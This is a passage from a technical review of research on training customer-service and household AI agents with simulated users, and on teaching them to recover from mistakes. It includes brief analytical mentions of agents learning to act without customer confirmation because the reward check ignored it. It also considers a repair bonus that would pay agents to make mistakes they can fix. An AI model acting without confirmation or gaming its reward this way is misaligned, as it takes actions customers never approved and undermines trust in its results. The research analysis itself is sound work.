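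Wang, Ma and colleagues suggest that a stricter user gives the agent too little feedback while it is still exploring. The stricter user accepted 33.1% of the agent's strategies, compared with 52.4% for the ordinary one, and scored 63.6% instead of 78.6% on expressing emotions and needs. If a good outcome took three accepted strategies in a row, each accepted independently at these rates, it would occur in 14% of conversations with the ordinary user and under 4% with the stricter one, so an agent that starts out weak would rarely find out what works with the stricter user.

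Changes in the agents' skills fit this explanation. After training with the stricter user, the planning agent was better at recognising unspoken needs but worse at proposing solutions. According to the paper, this is probably because most conversations never reached the point where a suggestion was appropriate, so the agent had little chance to practise making one.

The experiment can't separate the effect of a stricter user from the effect of a more reserved one. Changing the user also changed the grading, because the same simulator supplies the reward. Both comparisons used PPO, the older method that GRPO adapts. PPO without planning was unstable even with the ordinary user, so the very low result of 19.8 may partly reflect a bad run. The paper concludes that moderately demanding users may work best, but it tested only two levels of difficulty. The results show that this stricter user was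 worse, but they can't identify the best level.

### Limits on how far one reply can move the user

Another way to make a user demanding is to limit what a single reply can achieve. Zhu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *EIBench*, built 2,222 scenarios in which an agent has to comfort a user, resist pressure, repair trust after its own mistake or build rapport. The simulator tracks two numbers from 0 to 100, which its prompt calls anger and trust. After each reply it must choose a size of change for each from fixed tiers:

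| Tier | Change in points | Typical cause |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Small | 1–2 | A generic acknowledgement or a minor misstep |
| Medium | 3–5 | A reply that concretely addresses or mishandles the concern |
| Large | 6–8 | A reply that clearly shifts the user's stance |
| Extreme | 8–10 | An insult, total dismissal or a rare breakthrough |

The prompt also tells the simulator not to accept an apology too quickly and to respond less to repeated tactics. These rules limit how much a single reply can change the simulated user's mood, whether it is a kind sentence to a furious user or a clumsy one in a friendly conversation.

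They also limit what the agent can achieve in a whole conversation. Eight replies from the medium tier, the most that training allows, lower anger by 24 to 40 points, so a user who starts at 80 would still be at 40 or above. Zhu, Huang and colleagues therefore give each scenario its own start, success and failure levels. For a value x on either scale, the score is

(x − start) / (success − start) if x has moved towards success

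−(x − start) / (failure − start) if x has moved towards failure

with a minimum of −1 and a maximum of 1. If anger starts at 80, with success at 40 and failure at 100, a final value of 60 scores +0.5 and a final value of 90 scores −0.5. The reward is the average of the anger and trust scores. When a customer demands a refund after the deadline, success means less frustration and more trust, because few customers would be happy with a refusal. Partial progress counts too, so the rewards in a GRPO group can differ even if no conversation fully succeeds.

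The training method also uses the changes after each reply. Half the fall in anger plus half the rise in trust, divided by 100, gives a turn reward r_t, and the advantage of that turn becomes

A_t = A + 15 · (r_t − average r)

where A is the usual GRPO advantage of the whole conversation and the average runs over its turns. Suppose a conversation has an advantage of −0.8 and an average turn reward of zero, but one reply lowers anger by 6 points and raises trust by 6. That reply has a turn reward of 0.06 and an advantage of −0.8 + 0.9 = +0.1. Plain GRPO would discourage it along with the rest of the conversation, whereas this method slightly reinforces it. The same mechanism can do harm if the simulator over-reacts. A sensible question that annoys the simulated user gets its own penalty, even in a successful conversation.

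The researchers trained Qwen3-8B with Qwen3-Max as the user. On a scale from −100 to +100, the agent's score with Qwen3-Max rose from −22.4 to +22.4. With DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a user it had not trained with, its score rose from −23.7 to +16.6. Training without the turn rewards raised the score with Qwen3-Max only to −4.9, about 40% of the full gain. The difference was large in scenarios where the agent had to repair trust (+15.6 with turn rewards, −14.1 without). These comparisons seem to rest on single training runs.

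The tiers limit the size of a reaction but don't make it realistic, and nobody measured whether people's anger changes at this pace. No agent was trained without the tiers, so their contribution to the results is unknown. In a separate test, people played the user with 15 existing models and chose the better one in 4,416 pairings. Their ranking agreed well with the simulator's (a correlation of 0.82), but the test didn't include the trained agents.

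### Removing sentences after the user has written them

Prompting a simulator to be vague may also change what the simulated user wants, knows or tolerates. If the agent then does worse, it is hard to tell which change was responsible. Bao and colleagues avoid this by leaving the simulator unchanged and editing its messages afterwards. They keep the opening message intact, but split each later reply into sentences and, with a fixed probability, replace each sentence with a marker indicating that it was inaudible.

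In the flight example, the customer might write: "I'd like to leave on 14 June. A morning flight would be best. I don't want to pay extra." If masking removes the first sentence, the agent doesn't learn the date. The simulator still sees its full message, so it behaves like a customer who believes the request was clear. The task, the customer's goals and knowledge, and the reward stay the same. The customer's later messages may differ, but only because the agent responds differently to the masked message.

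Bao and colleagues trained agents with GRPO at masking rates of 0, 20 and 40%, then tested each agent at every rate. They also tried a mixture, which rotates the three rates, and a curriculum, which raises the rate from 0 to 40% during training. The table shows the success rates of the 4-billion-parameter agents on τ²-bench's retail tasks and on ToolWOZ, a set of booking tasks.

| Masking in training | τ²-bench, no masking | τ²-bench, 40% | ToolWOZ, no masking | ToolWOZ, 40% |
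| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No training | 46.7 | 32.0 | 77.3 | 69.0 |
| None | 53.9 | 41.2 | 85.5 | 74.6 |
| 20% | 45.1 | 40.2 | 84.0 | 77.1 |
| 40% | 47.1 | 39.2 | 85.9 | 74.8 |
| Mixture | 51.0 | 43.1 | 86.1 | 77.8 |
| Curriculum | 52.9 | 42.2 | 86.5 | 75.4 |

On τ²-bench, masking 40% of sentences lowered the success rate of the agent trained with complete messages from 53.9% to 41.2%. The agent trained with 40% masking did no better under the same condition, at 39.2%. Its success rate fell less when masking was introduced, but only because it started lower.

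The mixture scores highest on both benchmarks with 40% masking, but it beats the agent trained on complete messages by only about 2 points on τ²-bench and 3 on ToolWOZ. Its success rate on τ²-bench had a standard deviation of 10.3 points across repeated evaluations. On ToolWOZ, three training runs with identical settings differed by up to 6.1 points.

The experiments used only 34 test tasks on τ²-bench and mostly single training runs, so they could have missed a real gain of several points. Results varied among the 2-billion-parameter agents. On τ²-bench with 40% masking, the agent trained at that rate scored 38.9%, compared with 33.3% for the one trained on complete messages. On ToolWOZ under the same masking, the mixture and the curriculum reached 52.0% and 62.9%, compared with 63.7% for training on complete messages. The experiments therefore show no consistent benefit from masked training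 with standard GRPO, but they don't rule out a small one.

Training did change how the agents behaved. When masking removed the customer's "yes" to a proposed action, the untrained 4-billion-parameter agent asked again 74% of the time and went ahead 18% of the time. After training on complete messages, it went ahead 78% of the time. The database check doesn't penalise acting without confirmation. The agent trained with 40% masking instead got customers to say more. In tests without masking, customers wrote 28.7 sentences per conversation with this agent, compared with 19.1 with the agent trained on complete messages, and the conversations took no more turns.

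Masking isolates missing information well, but the marker shows the agent that a sentence is missing, whereas a real customer who forgets to mention the date leaves no such sign. Masking also doesn't imitate customers who are mistaken or change their minds.

### A larger model is not simply a stronger user

Before choosing masking, Bao and colleagues tried to vary the simulated user's strength by changing the size of the model. They trained one agent with gpt-oss-20b as the customer and another with gpt-oss-120b, then tested each agent with both customers.

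After four passes through the training tasks, each agent beat the other when tested with the simulator it had trained with, by 3.9 points with the smaller simulator and 8.8 with the larger. After eight passes, the agent trained with the larger simulator led by 3.0 points when tested with the smaller one, and the two agents tied when tested with the larger one. The four-pass results alone would suggest that agents adapt to their own simulator, but the eight-pass results don't support this.

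These differences are within the noise, and each agent had a single training run, so the reversal may be due to chance. It still shows that comparing two simulators at one point in training can mislead. Model size also changes several aspects of the customer's behaviour at once, so it can't be used to measure how demanding the customer is.

### Difficult customers who still supply every detail

Two other papers report gains from training with difficult users. In *Non-Collaborative User Simulators for Tool Agents*, Shim, Song and colleagues (2025) simulated customers who request services the agent can't provide, chat about unrelated subjects, get impatient, or send very short or unfinished messages.

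A separate module tracks which details the customer has given and makes sure the customer gives the rest before the conversation ends. For example, if a message breaks off before the date, the module marks the date as unsent and the customer mentions it later. The researchers also rerun any conversation in which the customer didn't convey the whole task. The agent therefore always receives the details it needs, even if it doesn't ask for them.

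Existing agents still did worse with most of these customers. The unrelated chat did the most harm, lowering success by an average of 29.1% relative to cooperative customers. Impatience often mattered less, even though an impatient customer stays cynical for the rest of the conversation after a first outburst. GPT-4.1-mini succeeded on 45.1% of τ-bench tasks with impatient customers and 45.5% with cooperative ones. τ-bench doesn't score the customer's mood, so anger does harm mainly by wasting time. Some agents apologised so much that they reached the 30-step limit, and the delay could make the customer angrier.

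For the training experiment, Shim and colleagues fine-tuned a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on simulated conversations about booking hotels, trains and similar services. One version learned only from successful conversations between GPT-4.1-mini and a cooperative customer, and another learned from conversations split equally among the four difficult behaviours.

| Customer in the test | Trained on cooperative customers | Trained on difficult customers |
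| --- | --- | --- |
| Cooperative | 91.6% | 93.5% |
| Requests unavailable services | 61.2% | 85.7% |
| Chats about other subjects | 83.1% | 87.4% |
| Impatient | 85.1% | 89.6% |
| Short or unfinished messages | 73.0% | 78.4% |
| Average | 78.8% | 86.9% |

About 60% of the average gain comes from requests for unavailable services, which require the fairly specific skill of declining part of a request and completing the rest. The gain was 5.4 points for short or unfinished messages, the closest match to masking. Realism is still in doubt because the same kinds of simulated customer appeared in training and testing. Nine annotators preferred these customers to simpler prompted ones about 70% of the time, but the agents never talked to people.

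### Personas fitted to real conversations

*Beyond Cooperative Simulators* (2026) starts from recorded conversations instead of a list of difficult traits. Its method, Persona Policies, adds instructions to the simulator's prompt without changing the task. With these instructions, the simulated customer might leave the order number out of the first message or answer only one question at a time.

A program writes these personas, and an LLM repeatedly edits the program. Each new version produces simulated conversations, which the method summarises with 19 measures, such as message length and how often the customer pushes back. The program's score combines a classifier's estimate of how human each conversation looks with a distance measure, which checks that every real conversation has a similar simulated one and vice versa. For τ²-bench, the real conversations are the 495 that Zhou, Sun and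 colleagues collected.

The search recovered a similarly wide range of human behaviour whether its initial program listed terseness, scepticism, frustration and ambiguity as possible traits or started from polite, forthcoming, trusting and patient customers. This suggests that the difficulty did not come only from the traits listed at the start. In a blind test, annotators judged the customer to be human in 80.4% of cases with Persona Policies, 80.0% with real people and 46.5% with the standard simulator. The test shows that the simulated customers' messages look human, but it does not show that they react to a mistake as people would.

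The researchers then fine-tuned two copies of a 31-billion-parameter Gemma model on successful τ²-bench conversations. They trained one copy only on conversations with the standard simulator, and the other on the same amount of data from a mixture of standard and persona-based customers. On tests with four separately designed difficult simulators, the second copy did better in relative terms by 17% on retail tasks and 8% on retail and airline tasks combined.

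They also tested both agents with 36 people in 239 conversations. The interface partly guided participants' behaviour by revealing the details of each task gradually and suggesting what they might do next.

| Result with people | Standard simulator | With Persona Policies |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Task success | 29.5% | 36.4% |
| Participant thought the task was complete | 56.0% | 62.6% |
| Unwanted actions | 18.6% | 10.2% |
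| Turns per conversation | 13.5 | 15.2 |

The paper's 23.4% increase in success is relative, and the absolute gain is 6.9 percentage points. If the conversations were split evenly, the margin of error is about 12 points either way, so a simple comparison can't rule out no effect. Unwanted actions fell by 8.4 points, which is also just within the margin of about 9. The comparison within tasks looks stronger, with the odds of success roughly doubling. The results with people are encouraging, particularly because fewer unwanted actions would mean fewer mistakes to repair, but they need a larger replication.

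### What could reconcile the results

Realistic difficulty may be part of the explanation, since Persona Policies is the only method here that fits its users to recorded conversations. It can't explain everything, because training with the stricter user in *RLVER* or the masked customers of Bao and colleagues didn't help even when agents were tested with the same kind of user. If lack of realism were the only problem, that training should at least have prepared the agents for those users.

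Both papers that report the gains also used a different training method, supervised fine-tuning, in which the agent imitates finished conversations. Persona Policies kept only successful conversations, so every example showed an agent managing to serve a difficult customer. In reinforcement learning, the agent has to find out how to do this itself. None of these papers trained the same agent with the same difficult users by both methods, so their results can't separate the effect of the users from that of the method.

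Reinforcement learning with difficult users can still work, depending on how the difficulty affects the learning signal. The agent that Phan and colleagues trained with MIMESIS performed better with unfamiliar simulators, and Yu and colleagues found gains with human users after making simulated users more varied.

Part of the answer is whether the agent can still finish the task. The simulated customers in Shim and colleagues' work eventually supply a lost detail without being asked, so even an agent that never asks gets another chance. A masked customer acts as though the agent already has the detail, so the agent usually has to ask for it or look it up. Otherwise, it may run out of turns or act on a guess.

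Success can also become too rare to learn from. This is a plausible problem with the stricter user in *RLVER*, but a less convincing one for masking, because the untrained 4-billion-parameter agent still succeeded 32% of the time on τ²-bench with 40% masking. If all tasks were equally hard, about 95% of groups of eight rollouts would contain both successes and failures for GRPO to compare. Real tasks differ in difficulty, and some groups would fail completely, but success was not rare overall.

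For masking, it seems more likely that credit went to the wrong turns. One rollout may fail because the order number was lost and another because the agent ignored a detail it had received. Plain GRPO penalises every turn in both, including a good question that came too late. Bao and colleagues got better results from masked training on ToolWOZ by comparing turns from similar situations, and turn rewards accounted for much of the gain in *EIBench*. Finer credit still depends on correctly estimating which replies helped. In *EIBench* that estimate comes from the simulated user, so an unrealistic reaction would still train the agent to behave wrongly.

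## Learning to recover after a mistake

Difficult users give an agent more misunderstandings to repair. The agent learns from this only if some of its repairs succeed and training gives credit to the turns that made them succeed. Studies that address recovery directly either put existing agents into conversations restarted at the point where something went wrong, or train agents on what to do after that point.

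### Sticking to an early guess

An early study, *LLMs Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* (Laban, Hayashi and colleagues, 2025), split complete instructions into pieces and gave them to models over several turns instead of all at once. According to Bao and colleagues' summary, this lowered performance by 39% on average, mostly because the models committed to early assumptions. In the flight example, a model might assume 15 June before the customer has mentioned a date, then stick to it after the customer gives the right one.

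When an instruction is split across turns, the later turns supply the missing detail but don't point out the agent's wrong assumption. Many real users would point it out, which should make it easier to correct, and others would give up. The 39% therefore doesn't estimate how often agents fail to recover with people.

Newer models still have trouble in conversations with missing information. *AppWorld-UL* (Chen, Trivedi and colleagues, 2026) contains 516 tasks in simulated versions of everyday apps. The agent may have to ask which shirt to return after finding that the user bought several, or ask for approval after finding that a price has risen. The best agent, using Claude Opus 4.7, succeeded on 48.6% of the tasks. GPT-5.5 succeeded on 41.8%, which rose to 78.1% when the researchers gave it the information it would otherwise have had to get from the user.

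This benchmark tests whether agents prevent mistakes by asking the user in time. The simulated user answers questions covered by a fixed list of facts and deflects the rest, for instance by telling the agent to decide for itself. Its rules don't cover objecting to a wrong purchase, so the results don't show how well these models recover from one.

### Conversations that start with a misunderstanding

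Kim, Nam and colleagues (2026) tested recovery by starting τ-bench conversations with a misunderstanding. Each conversation opens with three fixed messages. For example, a customer asks to "upgrade" a reservation, the agent assumes this means business class, and the customer replies, "That's not what I meant." The agent, either Claude Sonnet 3.7 or Claude Haiku 3.5, then continues the conversation with a simulated customer. In other conversations, the customer wants something the agent can't do, such as reserving an aisle seat, and asks whether the system supports it.

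Without help, the agents succeeded in almost none of the conversations with ambiguous requests and in about 20% of those with unsupported ones. To succeed with an ambiguous request, the agent had to complete the task and also file an internal report about the misunderstanding. The researchers had added this second step, and the agent's system prompt didn't mention it. In one conversation that counted as a failure, the agent apologised and began to sort out the request but filed no report. The near-zero rate therefore doesn't measure how often the agents would have satisfied the customer.

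In the paper's remedy, Reasoning Inception (*ReIn*), a second model checks the conversation against a list of known errors before the agent replies. If it finds one, it writes a short paragraph about what went wrong and what to do, which the agent receives as if it were its own reasoning. The method does not change the agent's weights or system prompt. ReIn raised the average success rate with every combination of models tested. It also helped with two types of error that weren't on the list and worked better than adding recovery instructions to the system prompt.

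The agent still succeeded only 18.5%, 25.9% and 25.9% of the time in three repeated runs on 27 airline tasks with ambiguous requests, with Claude Sonnet 3.7 in both roles. The second model detected the planted error in every conversation, so most of the failures came after detection. Some would probably have happened anyway, because these tasks are hard even without a misunderstanding. Running the same tasks without the planted error would show how many.

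The customer's vague complaint is realistic and leaves the agent to work out the problem. Kim and colleagues cite earlier research showing that such feedback is common in conversations with LLMs. But the simulated customers always react at once, whereas Kim and colleagues acknowledge that real ones often don't express dissatisfaction. The planted exchange also contains only messages, so the agent has misunderstood the customer but hasn't yet made a wrong change to a booking, which could be harder to fix.

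### One question at the right point

In their masking experiments, Bao and colleagues hide sentences of the simulated customer's replies from the agent. This allows a more precise test, because the researchers know what the customer wrote and what the agent received, and can return to the moment when a detail was lost. They selected 150 such moments in ToolWOZ booking conversations, copied each conversation up to that point and continued it four times under each of several conditions.

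| Change at the fork | Gain in reward (points) | Share of the full gain |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Restore the customer's original reply | +11.0 | 100% |
| Ask the customer once to repeat | +4.5 | 41% |
| Ask whenever something is masked | +1.3 | 12% |
| Tell the agent which booking details are missing | +1.5 | 14% |

The standard errors are 1.2 to 1.4 points, so the last two gains could be due to chance. A single question at the right point clearly helped, but less than half as much as never losing the information. Asking every time probably helps less because many masked sentences don't matter for the task, and each question delays the rest of the conversation.

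The researchers later found a mistake in how they had selected the forks. In 39 of the 150 conversations, the masked text didn't contain a required booking detail, and six others had partly wrong labels. In the 105 correctly labelled conversations, restoring the reply gained 11.8 points and asking once gained 3.0, or 25% of the full gain. In the 39 without a missing booking detail, asking once gained 7.2 of the 7.7 points gained by restoring the reply. Bao and colleagues suggest that the masking may have removed a search preference in these conversations instead. For lost booking details, 25% is a better estimate than the original 41%, so a well-placed question appears to help less than first reported.

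Telling the agent which details were missing helped surprisingly little. When asked directly, the trained 4-billion-parameter agents listed 62 to 65% of the missing details as missing, but they also listed 53 to 58% of the details they had already received. The much larger gpt-oss-120b listed 75% of the missing details and 2% of those it had received. Small agents seem to have trouble keeping track of what they know, but the forks suggest that they also have trouble acting on that knowledge once they have it.

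Some lost details are easier to recover. On τ²-bench's retail tasks, when masking removed an identifier such as an order number, the agent asked for it 76% of the time, and 94% of these gaps closed, usually because the customer repeated the information. Closing a gap took 1.4 extra turns and had no measurable effect on the reward. Conversations with a gap that never closed scored 28.9 points lower, but they made up only 2.8% of the total.

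The simulated customer in these tests patiently repeats a detail when asked. It has no reason to object, because it believes the agent received the whole message. That is realistic for a bad phone line, but many people would get irritated if an agent kept asking them to repeat themselves. The forks therefore measure how much a question helps when the customer is cooperative. They also concern lost information rather than a wrong action by the agent.

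### Mistakes that the agent could still repair

A wrong action can make a task impossible, in which case there is nothing to learn about recovery. He, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *PIVOTOPD*, measured how often this happens in ALFWorld, a text-based simulation of household tasks such as heating an egg. A program that knows the full state of the house can calculate the smallest number of actions still needed. If L is that number, an action at turn t is a *pivotal mistake* when

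L(after the action) > L(before the action)

Pivotal mistakes include actions that make the task impossible, for which L becomes infinite. Three Qwen3 models failed a total of 262 attempts, and 59% of these contained at least one pivotal mistake. The first typically came between turns 8 and 12 of 30, and the models then spent another 18 to 21 turns on average without recovering.

The researchers took the 72 failed attempts of the 8-billion-parameter model that contained a pivotal mistake and replayed them with different corrections.

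| Correction | Replays that succeed |
| --- | --- |
| None | 8% |
| The model tries the same turn again | 7% |
| One correct action at a later turn | 17% |
| The correct action instead of the mistake | 59% |
| The mistake stays, but the next two actions are correct | 58% |

Taking two correct actions after the mistake helped about as much as avoiding it. Most of these situations were therefore recoverable, and the model failed because it didn't find the actions needed to recover.

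Retrying from the same turn didn't help, which shows why ordinary training has so little to learn from. The researchers trained the model with *on-policy distillation*, in which a copy of the model with extra information scores each word of the model's own attempts. The overall failure rate on 140 held-out tasks fell from 79% to 56%, but the share of tasks that failed after a pivotal mistake fell only from 51% to 49%.

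The model learned to avoid the specific actions that had gone wrong, whose median probability dropped from 0.999 to less than 0.00001. But the correct action still had a probability below 1% at each of these turns, so a group of eight attempts would include it less than 8% of the time. The model had apparently replaced one wrong action with others, and in about half of the 72 tasks it made the same kind of mistake again.

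### Why practice is even rarer with customers

ALFWorld always lets the agent continue after a mistake until it runs out of turns. For an agent to recover in a conversation, the customer also has to notice the mistake, object and stay.

Suppose the agent in the flight example has learned to ask for the date in 90% of conversations and guesses in the other 10%. Of those guesses, 30% are wrong, and customers object to half of the wrong ones. Only 1.5% of conversations then contain an objection that the agent can answer. About 11% of groups of eight rollouts contain at least one such conversation, but only 0.6% contain two or more, so GRPO can hardly ever compare a good answer to an objection with a bad one. The agent therefore gets less practice at repairing mistakes as it gets better at preventing them.

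Even when a repair succeeds, plain GRPO gives it the same credit as the wrong booking that made it necessary.

Bao and colleagues tried the obvious solution of rewarding repairs directly. They took a 4-billion-parameter agent that had already trained with unmasked customers on ToolWOZ and continued its training for 40 steps with masked ones. One version received a bonus of 0.1 for any repair move, such as asking for missing information. Another received the bonus only when it recovered a masked detail, and a control received no bonus.

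Neither bonus measurably changed how often the agent made repairs. On 100 held-out tasks, the differences from the control ranged from −1.4 to +1.8 points, all within the margin of error. The bonus for any repair changed the learning signal in only 6.6% of groups, and the stricter bonus in 1.9%. In 36% of the cases where the looser bonus was given, it rewarded a routine question after the customer's opening message rather than a repair.

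The experiment used short single runs and a small bonus, so a larger bonus or longer training might still change behaviour. But a larger bonus could also reward the agent more strongly for making mistakes it can fix. In the flight example with the lenient simulator, guessing earns 1.00 on average and asking earns 0.98. If the agent received an extra 0.1 whenever it repaired a wrong booking, guessing would earn 1.03.

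Bao and colleagues also had the agent keep notes on what it knew and rewarded it for accurate ones. This lowered the task reward during training by 6.6 points. Within a group of rollouts, the accuracy of the notes barely correlated with success (between −0.07 and +0.04), so the extra reward mostly added noise. It reversed the sign of the advantage in 13 to 17% of rollouts.

### Errors in earlier dialogue systems

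Developers of spoken dialogue systems added errors to the simulation on purpose, because speech recognition often got users' words wrong and an agent trained only on clean text would be unprepared. *Investigation of Error Simulation Techniques for Learning Dialog Policies* (Fazel-Zarandi, Tiwari and colleagues, 2019) describes a set-up in which a simulated user writes a message and a separate error simulator corrupts it before the agent receives it. The masking experiments use the same basic idea.

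The study compared two ways of corrupting messages. An audio method turned the text into artificial speech, added recorded background noise and ran the result through a speech recogniser. A text method replaced words and phrases with ones that the recogniser had mistaken them for in real conversations. Both methods produced a score for the recogniser's confidence, which the agent can use to judge when it might be worth asking again.

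The researchers checked the simulated errors against real ones, using 64,830 transcribed user turns from a movie chatbot. In the real conversations, 48% of the recogniser's errors were wrong words and 33% were missing words. The text method produced similar shares, 53% and 31%, but missing words made up too many of the audio method's errors (58%). A classifier trained to distinguish real from simulated errors was right only 60% of the time for the text method and 63% for the audio method. When the confidence scores were included, its accuracy rose to at least 75% for the text method and 69% for the audio method, so the scores were less realistic than the words.

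The researchers then used both methods to train a simple policy for asking clarifying questions. They checked the errors, but not how users react when the agent misunderstands them. Today's simulators would benefit from a similar check. With enough recordings, a developer could measure how often an agent books the wrong date and introduce that mistake at a realistic rate, but would still need to know what customers say next.

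### Comparing turns from the same situation

Bao and colleagues found a better use for the agent's notes. Their method, State-Grouped Policy Optimization (STAGPO), uses the notes to find turns in different rollouts where the agent was in the same situation, so that it can compare what the agent did in each. It works in five steps.

1. Before each action, the agent writes a note that the customer can't see. It lists what the task needs, what information is still missing (the gap) and what the agent has tried so far in order to fill it.
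2. A program shortens the note to a key. On ToolWOZ, the key consists of the type of booking, the pending action, which details are known and how the last tool call ended. It leaves out the details themselves, so two rollouts that know different dates can have the same key.
3. Turns with the same key form a group if they come from at least three of the eight rollouts of a task.
4. Each turn in the group gets a *discounted return*, G = 0.95^(T − t) · R, where R is the final reward, t the number of the turn and T the last turn. A success counts for more if it follows soon after the turn.
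5. The turn's return is compared with the group's average, and the result is added to the usual GRPO advantage A of the whole conversation:

A_t = A + (G − average G) / (standard deviation of the task's rewards)

The added term can't go below −3 or above +3. Turns without a group keep the ordinary advantage.

A version of the flight example shows the effect. Assume that the booking tool now rejects a request without a date. Of eight rollouts, four succeed, so the standard deviation is 0.5 and the ordinary advantages are +1 and −1. Six rollouts reach a point where the agent has found flights but doesn't know the date:

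- Three ask for the date and succeed two turns later.
- One tries to book without a date and gets an error. It then asks, and succeeds five turns after the failed attempt.
- Two try to book without a date and keep repeating the call until they run out of turns.

The other two rollouts fail earlier. The three rollouts that get an error also form a second group, because their last tool call has failed.

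| Turn | Return G | Group average | Plain GRPO | STAGPO |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Asks for the date at once | 0.90 | 0.58 | +1 | +1.64 |
| Books without a date, recovers later | 0.77 | 0.58 | +1 | +1.39 |
| Books without a date, never recovers | 0 | 0.58 | −1 | −2.16 |
| Asks after the error | 0.81 | 0.27 | +1 | +2.09 |
| Repeats the call after the error | 0 | 0.27 | −1 | −1.54 |

With plain GRPO, the mistake and the question that repaired it both get +1. With STAGPO, the question gets +2.09, the highest value in the table, because the other rollouts in the same situation failed. The mistake in that rollout is still reinforced, though less than asking at once. But booking without a date averages −0.98 over the three rollouts that did it, compared with −0.33 under plain GRPO.

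The notes don't have to be correct for this to work. If several rollouts make the same error in describing a situation, their turns still end up in the same group.

### How much STAGPO improves

Bao and colleagues trained and tested agents with 40% of the customer's sentences masked. STAGPO starts with a *cold start*, a brief round of fine-tuning on 33 of the model's own successful conversations. The paper's main comparison is between STAGPO and GRPO without this step, but its appendix also includes results for GRPO with it.

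| Test | STAGPO | GRPO without cold start | GRPO with cold start |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ToolWOZ, 2 billion parameters | 76.8% | 72.0% | 62.5% |
| ToolWOZ, 4 billion parameters | 81.5% | 74.8% | 77.2% |
| τ²-bench, 2 billion parameters | 40.6% | 24.0% | 39.6% |
| τ²-bench, 4 billion parameters | 42.7% | 39.2% | 37.5% |

On ToolWOZ, STAGPO beats both versions of GRPO at both agent sizes. For the smaller agent, all three STAGPO runs scored between 75.7% and 77.4%, while the GRPO runs without a cold start ranged from 69.1% to 75.2%. But STAGPO needs the cold start. Without it, the agent scored 67.1%, below GRPO. Bao and colleagues found that after a cold start, the agent more often writes matching notes in different rollouts, so more turns end up in a group.

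The improvement seems to come from comparing turns, since an agent that wrote the same notes but was trained with ordinary GRPO scored only 60.1%.

The evidence from τ²-bench is weak. The paper reports a lead of 16.6 points for the smaller agent, but the lead shrinks to one point when GRPO gets the same cold start. The larger agent is only one point ahead of its closest competitor, the GRPO agent trained with a mixture of masking rates. There were just 24 test tasks. STAGPO also received partial credit for failed conversations on this benchmark, so some of its lead over plain GRPO may come from the different reward.

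Higher success doesn't necessarily mean better recovery, but STAGPO agents do seem to recover more often after repeating a tool call. During GRPO training, about 70% of conversations contained an exact repeat of an earlier tool call, and most of these reached the 16-turn limit. STAGPO agents repeated calls just as often, but fewer of their conversations reached the limit.

These are recoveries from failed tool calls and lost details. On ToolWOZ, the key has no entry for a customer's complaint, so a turn after "that's not what I asked for" could end up in the same group as a turn with a satisfied customer. A developer could add complaints to the key, but the simulated customer would have to complain often enough for turns after complaints to form their own groups. The customers in these experiments were cooperative, and Bao and colleagues didn't test the agents with other simulators or with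 people.

### Training on the turns after a mistake

STAGPO can only reinforce repairs that the agent has already tried. PivotOPD (He et al.) adds repairs that the agent would almost never find by itself.

Most environments have no program that can identify pivotal mistakes, so a larger LLM, the teacher, identifies them during training. It reads each finished attempt and its outcome, picks turns where the agent may have gone wrong, and names a better action for each. A turn counts as pivotal if the agent took a different action from the one the teacher named. ALFWorld does have such a program, so the researchers used it to check the teacher's choices. In 77.8% of failed attempts, at least one turn the teacher picked was within one turn of a true pivotal mistake, at least twice the rate for randomly chosen turns.

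The method then trains the agent in two ways. In *preventive distillation*, a frozen copy of the agent receives the better action as a hint and re-scores the words the agent actually wrote. Each word gets the value

log π(word | H, hint) − log π(word | H)

which is negative if the hint makes the word less likely. This discourages the mistake. The coaching method for MIMESIS also compares a word's probability with and without extra information, and like preventive distillation it can only adjust replies that the agent has already produced.

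*Recovery distillation* starts from the situation the mistake created. The teacher identifies the best next action. Given this action as a hint, the frozen copy writes a complete new response that leads to it. The agent trains on this response without seeing the hint. In ALFWorld, the method repeats this for a second turn after the mistake.

Writing new responses matters because of how small the usual update is for a rare action. If the agent takes the right recovery action with probability p, training on its own attempts changes that action's score by

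p · (w − average w)

where w is the credit for the action. With p = 0.001 and credit that is 1 above average, the change is 0.001. When the hinted copy chooses the action instead, the change depends on the copy's probability, q. If q is 0.8 and the credit is capped at 1, the change is at least q − p, or about 0.8, which is 800 times as large. This calculation treats the choice of action as a single decision, whereas a real response consists of many words, but it shows why rare repairs need outside help.

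### The same 72 mistakes after training

To test recovery, the researchers started differently trained versions of the 8-billion-parameter model right after each of the 72 mistakes and let each version continue by itself, eight times per mistake. In one case, the original model had picked up a tomato instead of an egg. From there, it put the tomato in the microwave and never found the egg, while the agent trained with PivotOPD put the tomato aside, took the egg and finished the task.

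| Training | Replays that recover | Mistakes with more recoveries than before training | With fewer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 8.3% | – | – |
| Standard distillation | 20.3% | 20 | 4 |
| PivotOPD, preventive only | 45.8% | 47 | 6 |
| PivotOPD, preventive and recovery | 72.7% | 60 | 0 |

The full method recovered almost nine times as often as the untrained model. Some of this improvement reflects better general ability, because an agent that is better at household tasks will also do better from an awkward starting point. The comparison with preventive training better isolates the effect of recovery turns, because both versions learned from the same kind of teacher. Adding those turns raised the recovery rate by 27 percentage points.

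A comparison with a strong agent that had no special recovery training would have helped. A competing method, RLSD, succeeded on 90.8% of ordinary ALFWorld tasks, close to PivotOPD's 93.0%, and might have recovered nearly as often as PivotOPD, but the replays didn't include it.

Better recovery had a small effect on overall success in ALFWorld. With a smaller model, the full method succeeded on 73.7% of tasks and the preventive version on 72.5%. This small difference is consistent with better recovery, because an agent that makes few mistakes rarely needs to recover. The effect was larger in WebShop, a simulated online shop, where training on one recovery turn raised the smaller model's best validation score by 21.5 points.

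PivotOPD also improved a model's results on real programming problems by 3.2 points, but that experiment did not use recovery distillation. For each task with failed attempts, the teacher examined only the last action of one failed attempt, so there were no later actions in which the model could recover.

### From a household to a customer

ALFWorld has no human-like user. If the agent picks up a tomato, the simulated kitchen reports this and waits. Its responses contain no complaints, impatience or explanations of mistakes, so their realism is hardly an issue. Nobody has tested whether PivotOPD's gains carry over to conversations with customers.

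If the simulated customer stays angry whatever the agent does, ordinary reinforcement learning can't reward a sensible question. Recovery distillation could still teach the question, because it takes its target from the teacher. However, this makes the teacher's judgement more important. A teacher can check an ALFWorld action against the goal fairly easily, but may be poor at judging which apology or question would satisfy an annoyed person.

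The simulated customer would also still determine which situations the agent learns to handle, because the teacher can only suggest an answer to the reply the customer actually gives. If the customer always gives the correct date, the agent learns only to repeat the call with that date.

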